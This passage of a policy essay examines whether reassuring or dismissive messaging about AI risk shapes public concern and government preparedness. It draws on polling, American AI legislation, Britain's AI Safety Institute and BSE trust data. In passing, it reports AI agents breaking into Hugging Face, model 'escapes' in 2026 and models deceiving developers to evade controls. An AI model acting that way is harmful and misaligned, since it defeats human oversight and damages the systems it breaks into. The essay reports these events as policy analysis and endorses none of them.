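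Another common way to reassure people is to tell them that a danger is decades away. In a study by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, participants read forecasts that "transformative AI" would arrive at dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the earlier dates made people only slightly more worried about their jobs, so a forecast of 2060 reassured them only slightly.

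Prior knowledge may limit how much people change their estimate of a risk. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60 percent raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The size of the shift is weak evidence about the public, because people who attend such an event are unusually interested in the subject and the study had no comparison group. The difference between newcomers and experts fits the pandemic evidence, in which coverage influenced people who had only just heard of the virus.

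An experiment on reassurance would not be difficult to run. One group would read a column mocking fears about AI, another a reasoned argument that the risk is low, and a third something unrelated. Everyone would rate the risk of AI after reading and again a month later, to show whether any effect lasted.

### The case for weak effects

Wåhlberg and Sjöberg (2000) reviewed the research in *Risk Perception and the Media* and concluded that the media probably influence people's sense of risk less than most observers assume. Many studies had shown only that coverage and worry rose together, which could happen because both respond to the same events. When coverage did have an effect, it changed how dangerous people thought a hazard was for society more than how much they feared it for themselves. People also rely on their own experience and on what friends tell them.

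Their review came twenty years before the Fox studies, which avoid that weakness by using chance differences in scheduling and channel position. But the distinction between general and personal risk is still useful, because someone may tell a pollster that AI threatens humanity without expecting it to affect their own plans.

Alvin Weinberg remarked that people are harder to "unscare" than to scare. If so, reassurance might be especially weak. The MMR scare supports him, since correct official statements did not stop vaccination rates from falling. The television evidence seems to contradict him, because Fox's sceptical coverage clearly affected whether people stayed at home, while the more cautious networks had a smaller and uncertain effect.

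Timing may explain both results. Parents who hesitated over MMR had already heard a frightening claim about autism, so officials were trying to remove an existing fear. Most of Hannity's viewers were not yet afraid, so he only had to keep them calm. If so, playing down the risks of a new technology is most effective before the first alarming stories appear. That period has passed for AI in general, but perhaps not for particular dangers that few people have heard of.

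Reassurance can also backfire. For example, a regulator who compares a contaminant with other risks can sound indifferent. In *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion*, Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues (2014) showed some American parents official information refuting the link between the MMR vaccine and autism. The information made parents less likely to believe in the link, but it also reduced the intention to vaccinate a future child among those with the least favourable attitudes to vaccines. If the study had measured only beliefs about autism, the message would have appeared to work.

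Results like this seem to be uncommon. Nyhan (2021) concluded in *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions* that corrections usually make people's beliefs more accurate, but that the improvement often fades. If reassurance about AI works the same way, a reader might be calmer for a few days after a sceptical article and then return to their earlier view.

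Mockery can also undermine efforts to keep the public calm. A columnist who laughs at people who fear a robot takeover tells readers that such people exist, and some readers will look up why they are afraid.

### What a small shift does to a national figure

A modest effect on individual readers can almost disappear in national figures. If dismissive articles lower readers' perceived risk by 5 points out of 100, and a tenth of the public reads them, the national average falls by half a point.

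An ordinary poll would miss a change this small. If answers vary as much as they did in the German robot experiment, two polls of 1,000 people each can reliably detect a change in the average only if it is at least about 1.6 points. To detect a half-point change, each poll would need about 10,000 people.

The 5-point figure is generous, because it is close to the whole gap between positive and negative articles about robots, and the negative articles may have caused part of that gap by raising perceived risk. But the calculation assumes that only a tenth of the public hears the message. If nine in ten people heard it, the average would fall by 4.5 points, and hearing it repeatedly might increase the effect.

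### Worry after years of dismissal

Americans' concern about AI is high. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, published *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* in October 2026. The poll found that 64 percent of adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. It also cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

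These polls show that dismissive coverage has not left Americans generally unconcerned about AI. It may still have made them less worried than they would otherwise have been, but the polls can't show whether it did. The Fox studies could estimate an effect because similar viewers had heard different accounts. Nobody has found a comparable natural experiment in coverage of AI.

The public also heard about AI's risks, since many news stories named some harm from it. A reader who saw Marc Andreessen call fears of catastrophe a cult could easily have heard the heads of the leading AI companies say those fears were justified.

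Some of the worry about AI has little to do with arguments about the technology. Trippenbach and colleagues report that only 31 percent of about 10,000 people surveyed in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025 were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Women and people on lower incomes were more worried than average. The researchers suggest that people who feel the economy already works against them see AI as part of the same problem. An article explaining why a superintelligent machine is unlikely would not reassure a worker who expects an employer to use AI to cut wages.

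People can also be concerned about something they think unlikely. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent can reasonably tell a pollster that they are "somewhat concerned". Trippenbach and colleagues cite research from before 2026 in which most people considered catastrophic risks from AI unlikely, although about 60 percent in various polls were concerned about losing control of it. Reassurance may have lowered how likely people think catastrophe is without removing their unease, and a poll that measures only concern would not detect this.

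Concern about AI was not very pressing either. Trippenbach and colleagues' respondents ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment among the world's problems. Internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after hundreds of experts signed the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when news reports linked chatbots to suicides.

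### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reported that public attention to AI risk surged. Coxon's departure closely matches the resignations "in conscience" that Kasperson and colleagues list as signal events.

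His resignation can't account for most of the concern in the autumn polls, since about 60 percent of people were already worried about losing control of AI in 2025. The 73 percent figure in the Quinnipiac poll comes from a different question, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure his influence. Measuring it would require polls with the same question shortly before and after he resigned.

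It would also be hard to separate Coxon's effect from that of other events that summer, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that the messaging firm held in July and August, before Coxon resigned. An argument for safety guardrails worked with both conservatives and liberals in these groups when it began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the break-in and ended with future catastrophe. Focus groups are not a representative sample, but these suggest that many people were receptive to such a warning before he gave his.

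Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded to the public attention with a personal estimate that the risk of extinction within a decade was above 10 percent. He also judged current models to be low-risk. He was well placed to offer that reassurance, but it was unlikely to calm readers much when they had just learned his extinction estimate.

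## Does low public concern leave policy unprepared?

Public concern is neither necessary nor sufficient for governments to prepare for a new technology's risks. Britain set up a government body to test frontier models, the most capable AI systems, in 2023, when few voters were thinking about them. By the autumn of 2026 most Americans told pollsters they were worried about AI, but Congress had passed no law on frontier models.

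Reassurance could still weaken policy in two ways. Voters who feel safe don't press for action, so politicians gain little by acting. Or officials believe the reassurance themselves and see no reason to prepare, whatever voters want. The second mattered in the BSE episode, when even slaughterhouse inspectors had heard that the danger was remote. The record on AI since 2024 also offers better evidence for the second than for the first.

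### When voters get what they want

The political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro compared hundreds of shifts in American opinion between 1935 and 1979 with changes in policy. In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), they found that when both changed, they moved in the same direction about two thirds of the time, compared with about half expected by chance. The two matched more often when the shift in opinion was large and people cared about the issue.

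Martin Gilens and Page were more pessimistic in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), which covered 1,779 proposed policy changes. They found that the average citizen's preferences had almost no effect once they accounted for what richer Americans and organised interest groups wanted. Critics replied that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about nine in ten of the proposals, which makes their separate influence hard to estimate.

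In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan and found that business usually got its way while voters paid little attention. Legislators relied on companies for expertise and had no electoral reason to defy them. Companies lost much of this advantage when takeovers became a prominent issue.

Many people have had opinions about AI, but few have based their vote on it. Suppose that 70,000 of a district's 100,000 voters want stricter rules for AI, but only 1,000 of them would change their vote over it. If supporting the rules provokes an advertising campaign that drives away 3,000 voters, a candidate who supports them gains 1,000 votes and loses 3,000, for a net loss of 2,000. If 5,000 people would change their vote over the rules, the candidate has a net gain of 2,000. A poll would show 70 percent support in both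 cases.

### From SB 1047 to the federal bills

American governments made most of their important decisions about frontier AI in little more than two years.

| Date | Measure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | California's SB 1047: safety plans, audits and liability for severe harm | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it |
| July 2025 | A ten-year block on state AI laws | The US Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 |
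| September 2025 | California's SB 53: published safety frameworks, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Newsom signed it |
| December 2025 | An executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court | President Trump signed it |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act: published safety frameworks and incident reports | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it |
| July 2026 | Illinois's SB 315: yearly independent audits from 2028 | Governor J. B. Pritzker signed it |
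| December 2026 | Three federal bills on frontier AI | None has become law |

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, which covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that this "could give the public a false sense of security", since smaller models might prove just as dangerous. A weak law can indeed reassure people. He also feared that the bill would harm innovation. He did not justify the veto by saying that catastrophe was unlikely, and The Hill reported that he insisted he still saw an urgent need to prevent a major one.

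Less than two weeks earlier, however, Newsom had asked at a technology conference which of AI's risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, and said that he couldn't solve for everything. Zoe Lofgren, a senior California Democrat in Congress, had complained that the bill focused on hypothetical existential risks and neglected demonstrable harms such as discrimination. So the view that the risk was speculative was part of the debate, though it's missing from the official reasons.

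Lobbying is a competing explanation for the veto. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi did not "buy for a second" that Newsom thought the bill was not comprehensive enough, and found it more plausible that he had made a political calculation under heavy lobbying. The public record does not establish what Newsom believed.

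Newsom's decision a year later is a useful comparison because he faced the same industry. GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reports that large companies spent millions on a last-ditch campaign against SB 53. Newsom still signed the bill, and said in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025) that it would strengthen California's ability to monitor, evaluate and respond to critical safety incidents.

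Two things had changed. Newsom's expert group reported in June 2025 that evidence of AI's contribution to weapons risks, and of possible loss of control, had grown. The new bill was also much less demanding for companies, as state legislators had moved from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Newsom may have taken the danger more seriously, or he may have found a less burdensome way to respond to it.

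The delay left policy measurably less prepared. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits from January 2026. Illinois is the first state to require them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and its requirement starts in 2028. Nobody knows whether an auditor would have prevented the escapes of summer 2026.

### The fight over state laws

The 2025 attempt to block state AI laws seems at first to have clearly come from officials who thought the danger was remote. That February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". His framing was dismissive because it presented concern about safety as a matter of temperament.

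But supporters of the block mostly argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in their race with China. Someone who took catastrophe seriously could accept that argument and want a single federal law. The block contained no federal safety rules to replace the state ones, which suggests its supporters didn't think such rules were urgent. According to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, the Senate Commerce Committee tried to save the block by making states comply if they wanted federal broadband money.

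The senators who defeated the provision seldom talked about catastrophe either. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who led the final move to strike it, wanted to protect children and musicians. Seventeen Republican governors objected to losing their powers. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene was an exception. She had voted for the budget bill without noticing the provision, and said she would have opposed it because nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. California and New York kept the power to regulate frontier models largely because politicians were worried about things other than catastrophe. This is some evidence against the view that attention to one kind of AI harm comes at the expense of another.

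Hochul said the RAISE Act built on California's law to create a common benchmark while the federal government lagged behind. She had also negotiated changes that brought the act closer to California's law, so the final version reflects a wish for consistency between states as well as concern about safety.

### A White House that changed its mind

The best evidence for the officials' route comes from the Trump administration. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities to find and exploit software flaws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) writes that the White House had spent months dismissing concerns about national security risks from AI, and that its main response to the subject had been to try to override state safety laws. He describes a remarkable shift after the announcement.

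The rival causes can't easily explain this timing. In early 2026, AI companies were spending more on lobbying than a year before, China was still a competitor, and the conflict between Washington and the states continued. The new factor was what officials had learned about the technology. Public worry was also rising and may have contributed, but a demonstration of hacking ability would have alarmed security agencies even if no voter had heard of it.

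The change did not extend to how the administration talked about people who had warned of the danger. In September, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described the administration's effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. Three weeks later, the administration unveiled a Super Intelligence Force led by the director of national intelligence, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Officials can evidently ridicule people who worry about a risk and still prepare for it.

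Congress had begun work by then. A draft, the Great American AI Act, would have set federal rules for frontier developers, but DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that it could override all three existing state laws on them. The draft was also weaker than the state laws on one point relevant to loss of control. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident left out models that use deception to evade their developers' controls. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought the override made it harmful overall.

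On 16 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding standards, compulsory independent testing and no weakening of state laws. They cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers, and called the risks "catastrophic and plausibly existential". By December three bills went some way towards these demands. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

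| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Binding standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| Republican backing | None formally for the revised bill | None | One representative |

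All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this last point a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. That shift would be hard to explain if legislators still thought the danger was science fiction.

The SAFE AI Act also shows how late preparation can come, even after officials are convinced of the risk. Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill passed. If Congress passed it in June 2027, those measures would start in December 2028, more than two years after AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

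### What the industry paid for

AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia also spent a combined $50.9 million lobbying legislators in 2025, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

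Donors funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, whose main donors include Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light national rules that override state laws. Fortune (2025) reported that the group promised at its launch to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Public First, which has substantial backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

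Most of the AI industry's advertisements in congressional races avoided the subject of AI, which suggests that the industry did not rely on telling voters that AI was safe. NBC News Clone's *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election* describes early advertisements from both networks about immigration raids, health care and President Trump. The Texas Tribune (2026) found the same in Texas. Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, explained that AI was not "the first thing on every voter's mind".

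Some advertisements did discuss AI policy. One attacked Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress in Manhattan, by warning of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to Leading the Future, asked people to help the industry "beat China" and keep jobs at home. It spent at least half a million dollars on advertisements that collected supporters' names, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. In August 2026 the group had about $50 million and was starting a campaign for data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

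None of these messages is about whether AI is dangerous. A voter could believe all the claims about China and still fear that people will lose control of AI. The super PACs were blunter about their opponents. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that those backed by Meta, OpenAI and Trump's allies in technology called safety advocates "doomers" and accused them of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic.

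Political spending can also weaken policy without changing anyone's beliefs. Molly White, a researcher who tracks the industry's political money, told NPR that the super PACs would use their victories to threaten other candidates. A legislator who has seen millions of dollars spent to defeat a colleague may drop a safety bill while still believing it is needed. To an outsider, this would look the same as complacency about the risk.

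The elections give little sign that the threat worked. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Bores, while Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future also spent $4.8 million, its largest investment in a competitive general election race, on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

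By then the public was paying attention. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that only 5 percent of the super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races, and attributed this caution to public anger over data centres and jobs. This fits Culpepper's account, in which business loses influence as an issue becomes prominent. The super PACs may also have preferred safe seats because a donor who backs a certain winner can expect a friendly hearing later.

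AI became a prominent issue mostly through its local, visible effects. On election day voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. People who press their council about electricity bills can stop a data centre, but this does little to prepare a government for an AI system that escapes its developer's control. The public can therefore be highly concerned about AI while exerting almost no pressure over a particular danger, so voters' influence on policy has to be studied one risk at a time.

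### Britain's institute

In April 2023 the British government announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI models. That November, at its Bletchley Park summit, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind. The institute would test new models for dangerous abilities, including helping with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

Voters had not demanded this. In the monthly Ipsos survey of the most important issues facing Britain, people mostly named inflation, the health service and immigration. They expressed unease about AI when pollsters asked, but a prime minister who ignored the subject would have lost very few votes. Rishi Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that May, and a week later hundreds of experts signed the statement on extinction. He also hoped to make Britain a centre of the AI industry, so fear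 of catastrophe wasn't his only motive.

In his speech announcing the institute on 26 October, Sunak said that losing control of AI was not a risk people "need to be losing sleep over right now", and that some experts thought it would never happen. He added that the consequences would be incredibly serious if it did, gave this as a reason to prepare, and funded work on the risk. The Southwood report on BSE had also paired a low estimate of risk with a warning, but ministers usually left the warning out.

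The case is strong evidence that governments can prepare before the public is alarmed, but weaker evidence that they will prepare adequately. Sunak said in the same speech that Britain would not rush to regulate, and the institute had no legal power to make a company hand over a model. The institute could build expertise quietly, but compulsory rules would have imposed costs on companies that could organise against them. Public pressure may matter more for passing such rules.

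Leaders can also lose interest in a risk when the danger has not changed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the focus of international meetings after 2023 shifted from safety to sovereignty, investment and adoption. An institution that exists because a prime minister was convinced of the risk is easier for his successors to weaken or close than one that voters would miss.

### Measuring readiness

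The date of a law is a poor measure of readiness, since the law may be badly drafted or unenforced. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader measure. It divides a country's position into vulnerability (background conditions that make harm more likely), coping capacity (what the country can use immediately after a shock) and adaptive capacity (longer-term policies that reduce the risk or prepare for it). It also suggests indicators for two kinds of danger.

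| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services | Population health and density |
| Coping capacity | Incident tracking, available security staff, speed of fixing software flaws | Emergency plans, trained responders, stocks of medicines |
| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists, security standards for infrastructure | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA, long-term emergency planning |

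In a trial on Australia using public data, Gandhi and colleagues identified possible improvements, such as larger medical stockpiles and better security practice across government. But they couldn't say whether Australia was ready, because they had no agreed standard of adequate resilience and no comparable scores from other countries. Rayner and Rip found the same difficulty with attenuation, where nobody knew the right amount of concern.

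A test of the claim about public concern could avoid this problem, because it needs only differences between countries and changes over time. Researchers would score each country's readiness (its coping and adaptive capacity) every year. They would measure salience by the share of people who name AI, unprompted, as one of their country's most important problems. To measure officials' beliefs, they would code what ministers say in speeches and committee hearings. If reassurance works through voters, readiness should lag where salience is low, even when ministers say they are worried. If it works through officials, readiness should track ministers' stated beliefs more closely than it tracks salience.

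The framework would need changes for this purpose. Vulnerability should be a control rather than part of the readiness score, since reassuring coverage does not determine a country's wealth or population density. Adaptive capacity includes AI literacy and citizens' preparedness, which may reflect public concern, so leaving them in could build the expected result into the measure. Researchers would also need to add indicators for loss of control, such as whether anyone has the legal power to halt a model, how many government staff can test one, and how quickly companies must report an escape.

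Even then, the sample would be small. Researchers would need about 85 countries to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.3 between concern and readiness. With 30, they could reliably detect only a strong correlation of about 0.5. Following each country for several years would help, but less than adding new countries, because a country's score usually changes little from year to year.

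A readiness score also has to predict how well a country performs in a disaster. Gandhi and colleagues drew on the Global Health Security Index for biological risks in Australia. The index's 2019 edition ranked the United States first and Britain second, and both then suffered heavy losses from COVID-19. Later research that adjusted for age and unreported deaths found that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths, but the United States remained a striking exception. Governments could check an AI score before a disaster by holding unannounced exercises, like the vets' surprise visits to British slaughterhouses in 1995.

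## Trust after a reassurance proves wrong

When an official reassurance proves wrong, people may stop buying the product, stop believing the people who vouched for it, or both. After March 1996, British beef sales fell by about a third but passed their old level within 15 months. Trust in officials changed on a different schedule, often for reasons that had little to do with beef, such as an election.

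Many risk researchers expect lost trust to return slowly. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1993 that trust is easier to destroy than to create, partly because people find bad news more visible and more credible than good news. Researchers call this idea trust asymmetry, and Britain and Japan have survey series long enough to compare with it. The American and Italian cases below have official findings and court judgments, but apparently no comparable surveys.

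### Shoppers went back to beef

Soon after Stephen Dorrell's announcement, overall beef sales fell by a third and McDonald's and Burger King stopped using British beef, according to Arthur (1997) in *Beef goes back on dinner table*. The Independent's *Beef sales 'never likely to make full recovery'* reports that Douglas Hogg, the agriculture minister, told a trade lunch he expected a permanent decline in beef eating.

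Beef sales recovered much faster than expected. Tesco's fresh beef sales fell by more than half but were back at their pre-crisis level by November 1996, according to Bentley's *Beefy sales let meat industry off the hook*. That was less than three weeks after scientists published the strongest evidence yet that BSE caused the human disease. In June 1997 national sales were 0.6 percent higher than in June 1995, which the Meat and Livestock Commission called "a huge vote of confidence".

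That was generous, because lower prices had helped sales recover. Bentley writes that supermarkets were "virtually giving the stuff away" after the announcement. In *Meat consumers' long-term response to perceived risks associated with BSE*, Burton, Young and Cromb (1999) estimate that a 10 percent cut in the price of beef increases purchases by about 15 percent. If beef was still 10 percent cheaper when sales returned to normal, people would have bought roughly 15 percent less at the old price.

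The comparison with 1995 also makes the outcome look better than it was, because beef had already lost some of its market to BSE by then. Burton and colleagues analysed household spending on four kinds of meat from 1961 to 1995, allowing for prices, total spending on meat and long-run trends. Their analysis also included the number of newspaper articles that mentioned BSE in each quarter, and the running total. In the second quarter of 1990, when the story of the cat broke, coverage reduced beef's share of meat spending by 5.4 percentage points, and the share fell to about 25 percent. Part of this was a temporary overreaction, but the loss was still 4.8 points at the end of 1995. Of the other meats, lamb gained the most.

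The 4.8-point estimate may be too high. It relies on a running total of articles, which can only rise, so it could include any gradual move away from beef that the trend terms missed. A second analysis in the same paper, using purchases by about 10,000 households up to March 1997, also found a lasting loss, but a smaller one.

Shoppers could sensibly trust beef again while still thinking that the government had misled them for years. By 1997 the meat was safer than it had been in 1990, because the government had taken cattle over thirty months old out of the food supply. According to NZ Skeptics' *Mad Consumer Disease* (2004), shops also reassured customers effectively by putting a rosette on packs of mince to show that the meat contained no offal and came from younger cattle.

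### Ministers had little trust to lose

A researcher was already surveying meat-eaters in central Scotland when Dorrell spoke. Smith reports in *How now, mad-cow?* that the researcher traced 50 of them and surveyed them again within three days, and suggests that the scare had lowered their trust in sources of information. Fifty people in one region cannot show how far trust fell across the country, or for how long.

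The longest series comes from the polling company MORI, now Ipsos, which has asked British adults since 1983 whether they trust various professions to tell the truth. Ipsos' *Most Trusted Profession* reports that 16 percent trusted government ministers in 1983, 11 percent in 1993 and 12 percent in 1997. With samples of about 1,000 people, the one-point difference between 1993 and 1997 is within sampling error, so the series shows no sign that BSE lowered trust in ministers. Trust was already so low that it had little room to fall, and BSE may well have given people a new reason for the distrust they already felt.

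Trust in ministers then nearly doubled, to 23 percent, after Labour won the 1997 election. The new ministers had not been in office during the years of reassurance. The effect wore off, and Worcester, in *The government's got a problem; not the Government, the government*, puts trust at 20 percent a few years later. Ipsos' *Veracity Index 2025* (2025) puts it at 14 percent.

Civil servants gained from the election too. The share of people who trusted them rose from 36 percent in 1997 to 47 percent in 1999, according to the Institute for Government. Many of the officials who had handled BSE were still in their jobs, so this rise is a reason not to read such polls as judgments of anyone's conduct.

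In MORI polls cited by Tim O'Riordan, an environmental scientist at the University of East Anglia, the share of people with little or no confidence in government scientists rose from 54 percent in 1993 to 62 percent in 1996. BSE may not account for the whole rise, because the same period included a bitter dispute over Shell's plan to dump the Brent Spar oil storage platform at sea. But that dispute was over a company's plan, and by then the public had more confidence in industry scientists than in government scientists.

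In March 2000 a House of Lords committee reported on the public's relationship with science. Its chairman, Lord Jenkin, told the Foundation for Science and Technology (2000) that there was a crisis, and cited BSE and genetically modified (GM) food as part of the background. But Ipsos found no change in general trust in scientists over the six years after it began asking in 1997, and that trust has since risen from 63 to 81 percent. People seem to have distinguished scientists as a group from those whose employer had a position to defend.

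### The Food Standards Agency

The Agriculture Ministry had been responsible for both the farming industry and the safety of its food. In April 2000 the government transferred responsibility for food safety to a new body, the Food Standards Agency, whose main objective was to protect consumers. The agency held its board meetings in public and published its advice to ministers. When the BSE Inquiry reported that October, the agency's chairman, Sir John Krebs, promised that "never again will vital information on food safety risks be withheld", according to Just Food.

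Early surveys were encouraging. A health minister told Parliament in July 2002 that 71 percent of consumers had heard of the agency and about 80 percent of those trusted it (Hansard, 2002). Only 13 percent of consumers were not confident in its work on food safety.

According to the same answer, the Agriculture Ministry had run no similar surveys before 2000, so nobody can say how much the new agency improved trust. The closest substitute for an earlier figure is a MORI poll described in Farmers Weekly's *Government not trusted on food safety* (1999), in which most people did not trust the government to tell the truth about food safety. The contrast with the agency's 80 percent suggests that people thought better of the agency, but the questions were different, and the agency's figure left out people who had never heard of it.

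About 60 percent of people trusted the agency in the last years of its annual survey, but only around 50 percent did after the question moved to a quarterly survey in 2008. Bryson and Purdon (2010), in *Quarterly Public Attitudes Tracker*, attribute most of this drop to one added word. Respondents gave a score from 1 to 7, and the agency counted anyone who chose 5 or more as trusting it. The top of the scale was "an organisation I trust" in the annual survey and "an organisation I trust completely" in the quarterly one, so people gave lower scores. The earlier fall from 80 to 60 percent is also hard to interpret, because the minister's 2002 answer did not specify which scores counted as trust.

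In a separate question, respondents rated their confidence in the agency's role in protecting their health. The share who were confident rose gradually and reached 63 percent in March 2010 (Atkinson, 2010, *Quarterly public attitudes tracker*). Bryson and Purdon point out that some of this rise may only mean that more people had heard of the agency, because those who hadn't tended to give neutral answers.

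Worry about BSE lasted much longer than the slump in beef sales. In 2000, three years after sales had recovered, 61 percent of people still said they were concerned about the disease, according to FeedNavigator's *Is food safety less of a worry now?* (2003). By 2002 the figure was 45 percent. In the 2010 tracker, a different survey, it was 16 percent.

People kept eating meat throughout. The agency's first survey found that 92 percent ate fresh meat, and a Just Food article on the results remarks that high anxiety often does not lead to action. Similarly, in the 1999 MORI poll, 86 percent were confident in the food they ate, although 54 percent were concerned about BSE. One explanation, given in the agency's later review *Understanding Consumer Trust in the FSA and Food System*, is that shoppers have little choice but to trust the modern food supply, because they have to eat and cannot inspect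 it themselves.

Falling concern can also be a bad sign. When concern dipped in the 2007 survey, the Food Standards Agency's chief scientist, Andrew Wadge, said this might reflect growing confidence in regulation or declining awareness of food hygiene (Organic Research Centre, *Food Standards Agency awards itself slap on back*, 2020). British concern about BSE was low in 1992, when the epidemic in cattle peaked.

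### Did distrust spread to GM food?

British opposition to GM food grew quickly in the late 1990s, and many people blamed BSE. They argued that ministers had wrongly said beef was safe, so the public didn't believe them about the next food technology. According to The Independent, a private MORI poll for ministers found that only 35 percent of people trusted the government to make decisions about biotechnology.

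*BSE eroded faith in MPs* (Goddard, 1998) describes a survey of students by the psychologist Neil Coulson that supports this account. Students who worried about GM food were less likely to trust the government for information after its handling of BSE. They cared most about whether a source had been right in the past. But a single survey cannot show whether distrust over BSE caused the worry, or whether some students were suspicious of both the government and GM food from the start.

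James and Marks (2006), in *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers*, used the European Commission's Eurobarometer surveys to track British opinion. The share of people who trusted industry, universities or government to tell the truth about biotechnology fell from 40 percent in 1996 to 34 percent in 1999, then rose to 50 percent in 2002.

The fall had obvious triggers. In 1998 the scientist Arpad Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had harmed laboratory rats. The next year, a laboratory study suggested that pollen from GM maize could harm monarch butterflies. Of the three groups, only government lost a statistically significant amount of trust between 1996 and 1999.

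The recovery fits Slovic's asymmetry less well, because within three years trust was higher than it had been before the fall. James and Marks found that people who answered more science questions correctly were more likely to trust, and suggest that this knowledge may soften the effect of bad news. Their evidence is modest, because knowledge and the other factors they measured explained only 7 to 10 percent of the main difference between trusting and distrusting groups. Each survey also had different respondents, so we don't know whether the people who lost trust were the ones who regained it. Alarming coverage peaked in 1999 and no one had become ill from GM food, which may be enough to explain the recovery.

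The series can't show the effect of BSE, because the 1996 interviews took place in the autumn, months after Dorrell's announcement. Other evidence suggests that the effect was limited. In July 2002 MORI asked 1,547 people whether, on five scientific issues, the government distorted the facts, acted in the public interest, listened and shared information. In Worcester's figures, critical answers about GM food outnumbered favourable ones by an average of 37 points, compared with 42 for climate change and 43 for radioactive waste. If BSE had especially damaged trust in what the government said about food, GM food should have scored worse than the other issues.

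BSE probably made British campaigners' arguments against GM food more persuasive, but Europeans did not need it to reject the technology. In the 1999 Eurobarometer, people in Austria and Greece were more hostile to GM food than people in Britain, although neither country had yet found a case of BSE in its own cattle.

### Japan's "safety myth"

Before 2011, Japanese power companies and officials told people living near reactors that a severe accident would not happen. Japanese critics call this the "safety myth". The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in its 2015 report on the Fukushima accident that the companies, regulators and government had come to believe it themselves, and that this left them unprepared.

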